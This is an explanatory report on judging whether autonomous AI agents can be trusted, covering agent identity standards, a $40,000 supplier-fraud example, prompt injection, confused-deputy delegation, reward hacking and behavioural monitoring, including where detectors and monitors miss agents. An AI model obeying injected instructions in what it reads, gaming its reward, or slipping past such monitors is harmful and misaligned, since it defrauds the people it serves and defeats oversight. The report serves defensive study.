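# Judging whether an autonomous AI agent can be trusted: identity, behaviour, data provenance and observability

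## Why is a valid credential not enough to trust an AI agent?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps, to reach a goal set by a person. A tool might be a database query, an email account, a web browser or a connection to a bank. The model picks a tool and fills in the details of the call. The surrounding software executes the call and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next step.

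Before an organisation lets a person or a program act on its systems, it usually asks for a credential, such as a key, a certificate or a token, that proves identity or permissions. Credentials fail mostly because people lose them or steal them. But an AI agent can hold a valid credential, use only the permissions it was given, and still do the wrong thing, because it chooses its actions at run time and whatever it reads can influence that choice. In May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and five partner agencies issued joint guidance on adopting agents. In its announcement, CISA (2026) named privilege escalation (an actor gaining more access than intended), emergent behaviours and accountability gaps among the new risks.

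### Neither an employee nor an ordinary program

Most security systems assume that an actor is either a human user or a long-lived software service. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) explains why an agent is neither, though the authors' company, Aurite AI, builds a control layer for this problem. A firm onboards an employee once and keeps them for years, or sets up a service once and runs it for months, but an agent may run for only a single task. If a control requires somebody to register each agent beforehand, people will skip the registration or find it so slow that they run the agent outside the control.

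A valid credential also does not show what an agent will do. A reviewer can list every operation a conventional payment service might attempt by reading its code, but this is impossible for an agent because the model composes each call at run time. This undermines "least privilege", the standard rule that an actor should get only the permissions its job needs. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, asks the public how to set least privilege for an agent whose required actions are not fully predictable at deployment.

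An agent with a valid credential may also not be registered anywhere. Anyone who can call a model's API can create an agent, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "shadow agents" for those that have no registered owner and run on shared keys or on access borrowed from a person. Even a registered agent can gain new abilities after it is approved. If someone approves an agent to read a calendar and later connects it to email or payments, it can do more without any new code.

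Not every agent needs elaborate oversight. Oswal and Cadeddu concede that simple checks inside the agent's own program are enough when its actions are few and fixed, no outside parties are involved, and nobody will ever need convincing of what it did. An agent that handles supplier invoices doesn't meet all three conditions, because suppliers are outside parties.

### A supplier with a new bank account

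For example, a manufacturing company might use an AI agent for accounts payable. The agent reads supplier emails, looks up invoices in the ledger and prepares payments, which go out with the day's batch. One morning it reads an email that appears to come from a regular supplier. The email falsely says that the supplier has changed banks and wants its outstanding $40,000 invoice paid to a new account.

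The fraud is much older than agents. It is a type of business email compromise, which cost victims $3 billion in reported losses in 2025, according to IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre. Only investment fraud ranked higher. *How I'd Use AI to Commit Fraud*, from OnlyCFO, a finance practitioner's newsletter, describes an attempt that nearly fooled a friend's payments team. The message appeared to come from the vendor's bookkeeping firm. It included a bank letter and a forwarded thread with the vendor's approval, copied in two people from the vendor, and gave a phone number for verification.

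Suppose the agent accepts the email as genuine and prepares the payment. It connects to the payment system and presents its token. Authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request, succeeds because the token is genuine, unexpired and issued to the accounts-payable agent. Authorization, which determines whether the requester may do what it has requested, also succeeds because the agent's job includes creating payments and $40,000 is under its limit. The supplier is in the ledger and the invoice is real and due, so every check passes and the payment system sends the money to a stranger.

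This is partly a failure of authorization, and finer rules would reduce the problem a good deal without removing it. Permissions usually name operations. A permission to send email, as Surapani and colleagues point out, does not specify the task, the permitted recipient or the person who wanted it sent. Permission to reach the payment system likewise leaves open which payments the agent may make. A rule that allowed payments only to accounts already on file would have stopped this payment. But suppliers really do change banks, so there must be a way to update the file, and whoever or whatever updates it will be reading the same kind of email. The company would also need to have thought of the rule beforehand, along with similar rules for every other combination of action and detail the model might produce. In *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break*, the trade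 publication PYMNTS says the biggest financial risk will likely come from an agent that does exactly what it has permission to do.

### How an email becomes an instruction

Suppose the fraudulent email also contains a paragraph addressed to software, stating that finance has already approved the change and that any assistant tool processing the message has full authority to update the supplier's bank details and pay the invoice. This is called prompt injection. The attacker places text in an agent's input, and the model follows it as if it were a legitimate instruction. The attacker doesn't need an account or password, only a way to get text to the model.

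OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a real email attack of this kind from 2025. The email was written as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. It told the reader's "assistant tool" that it had full authorization and directed it to extract an employee's name and address and send them to an outside location. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails about a new employee process. This figure comes from one email and one request, so it isn't a general success rate, but a fraudster can send the same email to many companies.

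The weakness comes from how language models work. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the database its instructions and data separately so that it never runs the data as a command. A language model, however, receives the company's instructions and the supplier's email as one run of text, from which it predicts the next piece of text. Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to favour the company's instructions or by marking the email as data, but David C thinks a complete fix may never come. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in finding one, also wrote that prompt injection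 is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", as Fortune (2025) reported. These are forecasts, not proofs, but a company deploying a payments agent today has to plan on them being right.

In OpenAI's experience, classifiers that screen an agent's inputs do not usually catch fully developed attacks, because detecting them becomes the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. If the paragraph addressed to software were removed from the supplier email, the email would still contain a false statement about a bank account, but no suspicious command for a filter to find. The agent might still act on it, as human clerks do. The distinction between prompt injection and ordinary deception is blurry in such a case, and the company could lose money either way.

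Security researchers call the underlying pattern the confused deputy, in which a privileged program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling what agents do, traces it to 1988. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines it using R, the set of permitted pairs of requester and resource. A confused deputy acts when (user, resource) is not in R, (agent, resource) is in R, and the agent accesses the resource at the user's request. In the paper's example, an employee who may not open the salary database gets everyone's pay by having an agent with administrative access look it up. Unlike that employee, the sender of the supplier email has not even logged in, and no reasonable administrator would give them any right to the company's bank account.

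The confusion can also spread from one agent to another. Surapani and colleagues describe a case where a user asks an agent only to summarise the invoices in an inbox, but one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent hands the request to a second agent that handles finance, without passing on the "read only" limit. This is a form of delegation, the passing of authority from a person or agent to another agent that acts for them. The payment tool then receives a valid credential from an agent that is allowed to pay. The tool can confirm the caller's identity but cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

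### Four explanations for the same payment

The next day, the company finds $40,000 in the wrong account. The log shows that the accounts-payable agent was properly authenticated and created a payment it was permitted to make. At least four explanations are consistent with this log entry.

Someone may have stolen the credential. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of multi-agent systems, lists token theft as a threat separate from the confused deputy. In token theft, an attacker copies a token and uses it from somewhere else. Receiving systems accept many common tokens from anyone who holds them, so a request with a valid token could arrive when the agent isn't running.

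Someone may also have manipulated the agent, as in the email example. That agent ran where it should, with its own credential, but followed instructions in text it should have treated only as information. An attacker can also change an agent's behaviour without touching its code by altering the tool descriptions the model reads when deciding which tool to call.

The agent may also have made a mistake without any attack. For example, a genuine supplier might have written about a new account for one subsidiary, and the agent applied it to another. Computer Weekly's opinion piece *When your biggest security risk has never signed a contract* describes an agent that finds a puzzling discrepancy while reconciling accounts, concludes that wealthy customers' records might explain it, and goes through them. Every call it makes is technically permitted. The piece says early deployments have failed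 this way but names none, so it is better read as an illustration than as a documented case.

The remaining possibility is that the agent was pursuing something other than its task. Developers train agents against measurable stand-ins for what they want, and an agent can satisfy the measure while defeating its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if training rewarded closing invoices by their due date, an agent might pay into a doubtful account because holding the payment would count as a failure. This agent paid despite having the information that would have stopped the mistaken agent. The agent incidents of 2026 are more relevant to this cause than to any other.

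A stolen token, a manipulated agent, a mistaken agent and an agent pursuing the wrong goal all look the same at login, and they may remain hard to tell apart afterwards. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that their identity, policy and audit layers do not collect the records needed to distinguish a bad choice by the model from a manipulated tool description or a compromised software component. The cause matters because each case needs a different remedy. Cancelling the token stops a thief but does little about manipulation, since the agent will get a new token and return to an inbox that still contains the manipulative email. A mistaken agent needs clearer instructions or better data. If the agent is pursuing the wrong goal, fixing the credential, the inbox and the data may not solve the problem.

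### Checking every request

Security engineers already have a principle for not relying on a single login. In the older model, an organisation defended the edge of its network and largely trusted whatever was inside. Zero trust, a term John Kindervag coined at the research firm Forrester, drops that assumption and requires each request to be checked, even if it comes from inside the network. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the standard US government text, compares the older model to an airport, where everyone who clears the security checkpoint can move around the boarding area and counts as trusted. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to the resource being protected. It also allows the check to include more evidence, such as the state of the requesting software, the time, and departures from previously observed behaviour.

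This means the accounts-payable agent's next payment should not be trusted just because the agent runs on a company server or has already made a thousand good payments. Surapani and colleagues place the check at each tool call and treat the model's output as a proposal that something outside the model must approve.

Zero trust fits agents imperfectly, though. Rose and colleagues define it in terms of per-request decisions, yet one of their seven tenets grants access per session and allows the requester to have been evaluated "sometime recently". That is reasonable for an employee, whose behaviour rarely changes much over a morning. An agent can pass its evaluation at 9:00, read the fraudulent email at 9:01 and prepare the payment at 9:02, so the check has to happen when the agent acts. But checking more often doesn't help if each check only validates the token, which is still valid at 9:02.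 Zero trust settles when to check and exempts nobody, but a security team still has to decide what to check.

### What else there is to look at

The team can use four kinds of evidence. Evidence of identity shows which agent this is, who runs it and on whose behalf it acts. Evidence of behaviour shows whether the agent is acting as it normally does, for example whether it has ever before paid an account it first saw the same morning. Provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and what has happened to it since, shows who could have influenced the action. Here it would show that the account number came from an email and not from the supplier file. The trace, the linked record of every step in the task, shows what the agent did and in what order. Booth and colleagues list identification, logging and the tracking of data flows as separate areas of work. Behavioural monitoring is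 not on their list, but Rose and colleagues describe it as one of the inputs to access decisions.

The four kinds of evidence help against different causes. Good identity evidence helps most against theft, and provenance helps most against manipulation. Unusual behaviour may accompany any of the four causes, so it can't identify the cause on its own. No evidence about the agent can establish whether the supplier has changed banks, so someone has to ring the supplier on a number the company already had.

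Trust here means a justified decision to let an agent take a particular action, based on the evidence available at that moment, rather than a status the agent keeps. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects customers to deceive the worker sometimes, so it caps refunds and flags suspicious messages, neither of which requires judging the worker's character. Similarly, a company can reasonably let its accounts-payable agent read the ledger and, a minute later, refuse to let it pay a new account. An agent's authority is what it may do at a given moment without further approval, and schemes such as the Agentic Trust Framework are for deciding how much authority it should have.

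## What can an identity system prove about an agent?

The log of the $40,000 payment names the accounts-payable agent, but how far that name can be trusted depends on how the agent got it. In many companies, someone pasted an API key, a long password for software, into the agent's configuration file. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* points out that such a key doesn't prove identity, because any person or program that has it can call the service. People also give agents their own passwords, and the log then records everything the agent does under the person's name.

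Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* reports a Gravitee survey of more than 1,600 technical leaders, which found that 46% still authenticate agents with shared API keys. Gravitee sells API management software and benefits if that number is high, so the figure is better read as a sign that the practice is common than as a reliable measurement. If five agents share a key, nobody can tell from the log which one acted, and cancelling the key stops all five.

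### From a running program to a named agent

A company that runs its own agents can do better with machinery that is older than they are. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a framework for giving cryptographic identities to workloads, meaning running programs, and SPIRE is software that implements it. With a password, somebody has to deliver the secret to the program and then protect it. SPIRE avoids this by having the platform examine the program and vouch for it, which engineers call attestation. For the accounts-payable agent it works like this:

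1. An administrator writes a rule that gives a name to any program with certain properties. These might be the user account the program runs under and the container image (the packaged copy of the software) it started from.
2. A SPIRE helper on each machine proves to a central SPIRE server which machine it is on, for example with a document that the cloud provider has signed.
3. The agent starts and connects to the helper over a channel that exists only inside that machine. It presents no password.
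4. The helper asks the operating system which process is at the other end, looks up its properties and compares them with the administrator's rules.
5. If they match, the agent receives a private key and a certificate that the server has signed, under a name such as `spiffe://manufacturer.example/agent/accounts-payable`. The certificate expires after an hour by default, and the helper renews it.

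The payment system can now check that the caller is a program that matched the rule on a company machine. How much this proves depends on the rule. If the administrator listed only the user account, any other program running under that account gets the same name, including a script that the agent wrote and started. Ten copies of the agent will also share one name unless somebody gives each its own.

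### A token that names both the clerk and the agent

The certificate identifies the agent but not the person it is working for. Suppose Maria, a clerk in accounts payable, starts the morning's run. The agent could log in as Maria, but then the payment system couldn't distinguish its actions from hers.

OAuth, the standard that most web services use to give one program limited access to another, has an extension for this case called token exchange. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published it in 2020. The agent sends two tokens to the company's authorization server, the service that issues tokens. Maria's token goes in as the "subject token" and the agent's own, which can be a token form of its SPIFFE identity, as the "actor token". The agent also specifies which system it wants to call and what it wants to do there. The server verifies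 both tokens, checks its policy on whether this agent may act for Maria, and signs a new token with fields like these:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | login.manufacturer.example | The server that issued the token |
| `sub` | maria | The person whose authority the agent is using |
| `act` | `spiffe://manufacturer.example/agent/accounts-payable` | The agent that is using it |
| `aud` | payments.manufacturer.example | The only system that should accept the token |
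| `scope` | payments:create | What the holder may do there |
| `exp` | 09:10 | When the token expires |

(In a real token, `act` contains a small record with its own `sub` field, and `exp` is a count of seconds since 1970.)

Unlike with a shared key, the log can now show that the agent made the payment and was acting for Maria. If someone copies the token and presents it to the ledger, the ledger should refuse it because of the `aud` field. The payment system would still accept a copy, so NIST recommends using Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, a protocol that ties the token to a key only the agent holds and requires the agent to sign each request with that key. A stolen token then becomes a much less likely explanation for the missing $40,000, although an attacker who controlled the agent's process could still sign requests.

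Everything in the table also depends on the authorization server's signing key. In September 2026 NIST and CISA finished their guidance on protecting tokens, and Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes one of the attacks that prompted it. Foreign attackers used a stolen commercial signing key to forge tokens for government email accounts and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. Anyone who holds the company's key can write "maria" and any agent's name into a token, and the payment system will accept the signature as valid.

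The `scope` field is the weakest part of the example because, like most permissions, it names only an operation. A newer OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can put the amount and the receiving account into the token. That would stop the agent from getting approval for one account and then paying another. It would not help with the supplier email, though. The agent would copy the fraudster's account number into its request, and the server would sign it unless the server had another record to check the number against.

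### Adding a second agent

Now suppose the company splits the job, so that the accounts-payable agent approves invoices and a treasury agent makes the payments. The accounts-payable agent gets a token addressed to the treasury agent. The treasury agent takes this token to the authorization server as the subject token, adds its own identity as the actor token, and receives a new one addressed to the payment system. The part that records who is acting now looks like this:

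```
"sub": "maria",
"act": {
  "sub": "spiffe://manufacturer.example/agent/treasury",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://manufacturer.example/agent/accounts-payable"
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the agent acting now, and the one nested inside it identifies the agent that acted before. A third agent would add another layer. Engineers call this a delegation chain, and an investigator could follow it from the payment back to Maria.

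The chain of actors recorded in a token is a weaker control than it looks. Under the token-exchange standard, the receiving system must base its decision on the token's top-level fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. If one of those earlier actors is an agent that reads strangers' email, a payment system that follows the standard can't refuse the payment for that reason. The company has to put that rule in the authorization server, which can refuse the token exchange.

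The standard also doesn't require each new token to carry less authority than the one before. A read-only limit on Maria's run would last only if the server's policy enforced it at every exchange. The chain grows only when agents exchange tokens. If the accounts-payable agent instead gives the treasury agent a token addressed to the payment system, and nothing ties that token to a key, the treasury agent can use it without appearing in the record.

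The chain also leaves out the sender of the supplier email, so it starts with Maria even if a stranger's message led to the payment.

### What NIST has proposed, and which drafts count

The concept paper that Booth and colleagues published in February 2026 proposes a project and does not set rules. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) would apply existing identity standards to agents, build examples with commercial products and publish the results as a practice guide. The candidate standards include SPIFFE, OAuth and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools that itself relies on OAuth. The paper limits the first phase to agents inside an enterprise and excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. If the supplier's own invoicing agent wrote to the company, the project as first proposed would not have covered it.

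Much of the paper consists of questions, some of them basic, such as what information an agent's identity should contain and whether it should change with each task. Booth and colleagues ask how agents can log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way, and how to bind each action to a human authorization so that nobody can later deny it. They also ask which controls help prevent prompt injection, both when the attacker addresses the model directly and when the text arrives in something the agent reads, and what can limit the damage after an injection. A delegation chain helps bind actions to a human, but it does not stop an injection.

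In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) reports over 600 formal responses. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that he told the Authenticate 2026 conference there were around 650 emails, most with dozens of pages attached. More respondents favoured adapting existing standards than replacing them. NIST has also decided to look at consumer uses, where a company has little control over the agent it deals with and may struggle to tell it from a person.

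In late October NIST followed with ten design tenets, set out in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) and summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under the tenets, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its permissions should stay separate from whatever it decides to try. NIST concedes that current standards and products do not fully meet every tenet. As of mid-November 2026, the project was still collecting comments. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI, for "super intelligence", is now the US government's term for AI) summarises the responses, but the draft project description is still to come, so a company that needs to identify its agents this year can't wait for the practice guide.

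The IETF's work on identity is at several stages, which the label "Internet-Draft" doesn't distinguish because anyone may submit a draft. Token exchange is a published standard. IETF working groups have taken up three newer efforts that are relevant to agents. Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) deals with programs that call each other across different systems. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant lets an application use a company's login service to get access to another application on a user's behalf. NIST described both in August as emerging standards. The third, Transaction Tokens, addresses the gap in the delegation chain by carrying the context of the original request from call to call, so that authority can shrink as agents pass it on.

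*Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) has a much lower standing. It is an individual draft written at CyberSecAI, a security company, and has no working group behind it. It defines no protocol and expires on 6 October 2026.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains the login standard built on OAuth, has a community group on identity for AI that published a white paper in October 2025. The OpenID Foundation (2026) drew on that paper in answering a separate NIST request about securing agents. Both documents are contributions to a discussion, not standards. The foundation's more concrete AuthZEN specification gives applications a common way to send access queries to an outside decision service, which could suit a company that wants one set of payment rules for all its agents.

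### Agents that nobody registered

An identity system can identify an agent only if somebody has registered it. A clerk can automate invoice entry with a script of a few dozen lines that sends each email to a model and runs the commands that come back. The script runs on the clerk's laptop under the clerk's login. SPIRE has no rule for it, and it never requests its own token from the authorization server, so the payment system can't distinguish it from the clerk.

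Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, argue that such tools could multiply, because agents also write scripts and set up automations, some of which call models themselves. Their model of the number of unapproved tools, X, from one month to the next is

X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) X(t) + ρA(t)

Here δ is the share of tools that the company retires each month, φ is the share that are agents or contain one, and σ is the number of new tools each of those creates in a month. The last term is the number of tools that people add, where A is the number of employees using unapproved agents and ρ is the number of tools each employee makes. If σφ is greater than δ, the number of tools grows exponentially. For example, if a tenth of the tools are agentic and each of those makes one new tool a month, the company has to retire more than a tenth of the total every month to prevent this. But Canale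 and Soulis know of no measurement of σ and don't claim that any company has crossed the threshold, so this is a reason to look for unregistered agents rather than a forecast.

Agents are hard to identify by their behaviour because ordinary programs can behave the same way. A detector might, for instance, look for programs that keep a connection open to an outside service while running commands on the machine. Canale and Soulis describe a "behavioural twin", an ordinary script that does exactly what an agent does, except that the service it connects to is not an AI model. If β stands for everything observable about a program's behaviour, and an agent a and a script b have β(a) = β(b), then any detector that uses only β must give the same result for both. It either misses the agent or wrongly flags the script. Canale and Soulis call this statement trivial, and it is, but ordinary software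 on a developer's laptop routinely comes close to being a behavioural twin.

The test used 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads on one Windows laptop, with five runs of each. Three of the harmless workloads ran the same scripts as the agents, but connected to services such as a public index of software packages. Two detection rules based on behaviour found 9 and 10 of the 12 agents. Each rule also flagged 4 of the 9 harmless workloads, which were the three that shared the agents' scripts and a routine software installation. The paper's own tool, Agent Detector, first checks whether a program is communicating with an AI service, and only then whether it runs commands. It found all 12 agents in most runs and flagged none of the harmless workloads.

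That perfect score overstates how well the tool works, as Canale and Soulis say themselves. They had corrected two of the tool's rules after seeing it fail on this same set of tests, and it caught two of the agents in only three of five runs. With 12 agents, the 95% confidence interval for the share it finds runs from 74% to 100%. The tests also scanned each agent within seconds of its start, whereas the deployed tool scans once an hour. The delay matters because many AI services share network addresses with unrelated websites, and the tool can recognise them only while the laptop still stores a record of looking up the service's name. In a separate test with four such services, the tool could no longer identify any of the connections after 295 seconds, though all of them were still open. When an agent connected only intermittently, the tool caught it in 15 of 40 scans made at random moments.

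The tool completely missed an agent that reached its model through an unknown relay, one that ran for five seconds and one inside a Linux environment on the same laptop. The clerk's script could easily be any of these. Behaviour may still be useful for watching an agent the company already knows about, which is a different problem from finding an unknown one.

The payment system can require more than a clerk's password before it pays, but a second login step doesn't prove that a person is present. According to Biometric Update, Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells face verification, told the Authenticate conference that a password or passkey alone can't show whether the human or the agent gave the approval. The remedy he proposes is his company's product, but his point applies to any credential that an agent can use.

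### What the name leaves out

Sharif writes in an individual draft that "OAuth authenticates the container", meaning that the standard identifies the registered application but not the thing inside it that makes the decisions. This is a little unfair to a company that also uses SPIFFE, which can give every running copy its own name, but neither system examines the model.

Overnight, the provider of the accounts-payable agent's model might replace it with a newer version, a colleague might edit the prompt that the agent loads from a database, and one of the agent's tool servers might change a tool's description. The container image would stay the same, so the next morning the agent would match the same rule and get the same name, but it might handle the supplier's email quite differently.

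A company can close part of this gap by attesting more. It can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes, for the approved prompt and tool descriptions, and refuse a certificate to an agent whose copies don't match. Sharif distinguishes this kind of evidence, which anyone can recompute, from a signed claim. For a model that runs on the provider's computers, the company will usually have only the provider's claim about which version answered. Tools are also hard to verify. In Sharif's own survey of more than 1,900 MCP servers, again a vendor's figure, 99.4% had no cryptographic identity verification, so an agent had no sure way of knowing which server it was talking to. And a fingerprint of the prompt covers only the instructions the agent started with, not text it reads later, such as the supplier's email.

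Even complete attestation would not show whether the payment is right. In the $40,000 case, every field of the token can be accurate. Maria started the run, the accounts-payable agent approved the invoice, and the treasury agent then made the payment. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and a token could have a field for that. For this payment it might read "pay the supplier's outstanding invoice at its new bank", which would accurately describe what the agent was trying to do.

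## How is an agent's normal behaviour established, and what does a departure from it show?

A security team needs to know which agent is acting and whether it is acting as it normally does. Software that checks the latter learns a statistical or rule-based description of normal activity, called a behavioural baseline, and raises an alert when new activity departs from it.

Security teams have long used baselines for employees' accounts. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tests several of the usual cues on simulated logs modelled on what Google has published about its infrastructure. The cues include an employee using production tools at night, an account that appears in Zurich and then in São Paulo 40 minutes later, and an account reading far more data than usual. These cues work because people sleep, can be in only one place at a time, and read at a limited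 speed.

An agent has none of these limits. The accounts-payable agent may run at 3:00 because a batch of invoices arrived late. Its requests come from whichever data centre has capacity, and ten copies under the same name can run in different cities. Its activity rises and falls with the workload, so a normal increase on the last day of the month can look like theft. A useful baseline therefore has to describe how the agent does its tasks, including the tools it calls, the order of the calls and the amount of data each task needs.

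### Scores for novelty and volume

The simplest baseline is a list of what each agent has done before. Each entry pairs an agent with, for example, a database it has read or an outside address it has contacted. A pair that isn't on the list triggers a novelty alert.

For quantities, the baseline keeps an average and a standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from the average. It then gives each new value x a score

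z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the accounts-payable agent reads an average of 40 ledger records per task, with a standard deviation of 8. A task that reads 56 records is (56 − 40) / 8 = 2 standard deviations above the average, and a task that reads 120 is 10 above. If the company sets the alert level at 3 standard deviations, or 64 records, only the second task raises an alert.

If the counts followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of harmless tasks would score 2 or more and about 0.13% would score 3 or more. At 1,000 tasks a day, an alert level of 2 would produce 23 false alerts a day, and a level of 3 would produce one or two. Real workloads fit the curve less well. A harmless task for a supplier with 200 open invoices scores 20, while a thief who has the agent read 15 extra records per task usually stays below the alert level.

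It helps to compare an agent's behaviour with what is normal in the same circumstances. Canale's first baselines missed attackers who copied whole database tables, because none of them covered the logs that recorded the copying. With added scores for each account, table and hour of the day, Canale detected 29 of 39 such thefts with no extra false alarms. Baselines that ignored the hour raised alerts on the nightly backups and missed most of the abnormal copying between sites. The fix was designed after the gap was found, so it would probably do less well on thefts that nobody had anticipated. For the accounts-payable agent, the equivalent would be one baseline for ordinary days and another for month end.

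### Unusual hours and unusual orders

An agent's activity can be unusual even when each measure of it is normal. For example, an agent might read a normal number of records and contact a normal number of addresses in the same hour, when it rarely does both together. Outlier detection represents each hour of activity as a row of numbers, such as calls to each system, refused requests, distinct destinations and bytes sent, and looks for unusual combinations.

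Canale used Isolation Forest, a common algorithm for this that doesn't need hand-written rules or examples of attacks. It picks one of the numbers at random, splits the hours into two groups at a random value, and keeps splitting until each hour is alone. It repeats this process many times and scores each hour by the average number of splits needed to isolate it. An unusual hour takes fewer splits than a typical one.

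Someone still has to choose the alert level. Canale set it at the 99.5th percentile of the training hours, so about one hour in 200 will raise an alert even if nothing has changed. A company with 1,000 agents running around the clock would get about 120 such alerts a day.

An hourly summary also omits the order of events, so it can't show whether an agent looked up a supplier before or after paying. A sequence model learns which events usually come next. Canale's version reduces each event to a short token that records the system, the action, the outcome and one coarse detail. It records what followed each pair of tokens, and once a pair has occurred 20 times, it flags any event that is not among the ten most likely to come next. The tokens don't include times, so the model can't distinguish ten payments in a second from ten in a day.

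Such a model can only detect differences that the tokens record. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) simplifies much further, reducing a run to a string made from four letters. X stands for reading something new, E for an action such as writing a file or changing a record, V for a check such as reading back what the agent has just written, and P for planning. A payment might become X-X-E-V, for reading the email, looking up the invoice, creating the payment and checking it. The string would be the same whether the money went to the supplier or to a stranger. The P labels also come from the agent's own model, because planning does not reliably show in tool calls, so a manipulated agent would be supplying some of the evidence about itself.

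### Rules learned from normal runs

Another approach is to learn what a particular task requires. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) does this with tool calls recorded at a gateway between the agent and its tools, so it needs no access to the agent's prompt or reasoning. One of its test agents directs patients to hospital departments. The agent gets a list of symptom keywords, then asks for recommended departments, then fetches a checklist from each.

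A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress might get the orthopaedics checklist before the psychiatry one or after it, and either order is normal. TraceAegis allows for this by sorting tools into levels according to where they appear across all normal runs. The keyword tool goes on the first level, the recommendation tool on the second and the department tools on the third. Tools on the same level can run in any order. TraceAegis then cuts each run into short units that pass through the levels, such as keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics.

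A language model turns the details of each unit into a rule, such as that patients with knee pain go to orthopaedics. It then merges similar rules into one, such as that patients with knee or arm pain go to orthopaedics. For each new run, TraceAegis checks whether each unit has occurred before and, if it has, whether its details fit the rule. A run that fetches a department's checklist before looking at the symptoms fails the first check because its steps are in the wrong order, while one that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails the second.

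The other test agent submits purchase requests for a simulated car manufacturer, which is close to accounts payable. For each agent, Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs followed a sequence of calls that normal runs never did, and the other half followed a familiar sequence with the wrong details, such as sending a request for a service to the equipment division. These are the results for the purchasing agent:

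| Method | Unfamiliar sequence (150 runs) | Wrong details (150 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 without learned rules | 143 caught | 84 caught |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | 150 caught | 130 caught |
| TraceAegis with Gemma-3-27B, a smaller model | 150 caught | 64 caught |

The learned rules clearly help, but catching wrong details depends heavily on which language model applies the rules. The published scores imply that TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 wrongly flagged about 7% of the normal purchasing runs and 3% of the normal hospital runs.

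Liu and colleagues then tried TraceAegis on an agent that searches for software vulnerabilities at a technology company, while the company's testers attacked the agent. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 altered runs. In one attack, text hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had verified its findings. This test is more realistic than the one on generated runs, but the agent followed the same five stages every time, which suits a system that learns the order of steps. The paper doesn't report the number of false alarms in this test.

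*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) objects that TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each scenario. That requirement is reasonable for an agent that only handles invoices. But a general office assistant might never do the same task twice, so TraceAegis would have little to learn from.

### Detecting a failure while the agent is still running

The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) sorts detectors of abnormal behaviour by whether they target execution failures, safety risks or both. A failing agent may repeat itself or lose track of its goal, but a manipulated agent can work very efficiently for the attacker.

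Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, mostly studies failures and describes a monitor that turns each step of a run into a row of numbers. These describe what the agent wrote, how uncertain the model was about its words, and what happened when it called a tool. A small network trained only on healthy runs predicts the next step, and the monitor measures the prediction error, called the surprise.

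Many failures develop slowly, with no single step that looks alarming. The monitor therefore keeps a running total, using a method from industrial quality control called CUSUM:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − κ)

Here z(t) is the surprise at step t on a standard scale, and κ is an allowance the monitor subtracts at every step. Suppose κ is 1 and the alarm level is 4. If every step has a surprise of 1.5, the total grows by 0.5 per step and passes the alarm level at the ninth step. In a healthy run most steps score below the allowance, so the total keeps falling back to zero. Dubey sets the alarm level using healthy runs left out of the network's training data.

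The study covers 2,823 runs with three agent frameworks, three models running locally and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dubey writes in one place that all the runs used real tools and in another that 770 did. He caused most of the failures deliberately, for example by corrupting a tool's output. Across nine collections of runs, the monitor caught 48% to 100% of the agents stuck in a loop. It caught at most 20% of those that received the wrong document, the failure most like trusting a fraudulent email.

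The running total also takes time to grow. When a run continued for at least nine steps after the failure began, the monitor caught 40 percentage points more failures than a simpler method with no memory. When it continued for three steps or fewer, the monitor caught 9 points more. After reading the supplier's email, the accounts-payable agent may need only two more calls to change the account and create the payment.

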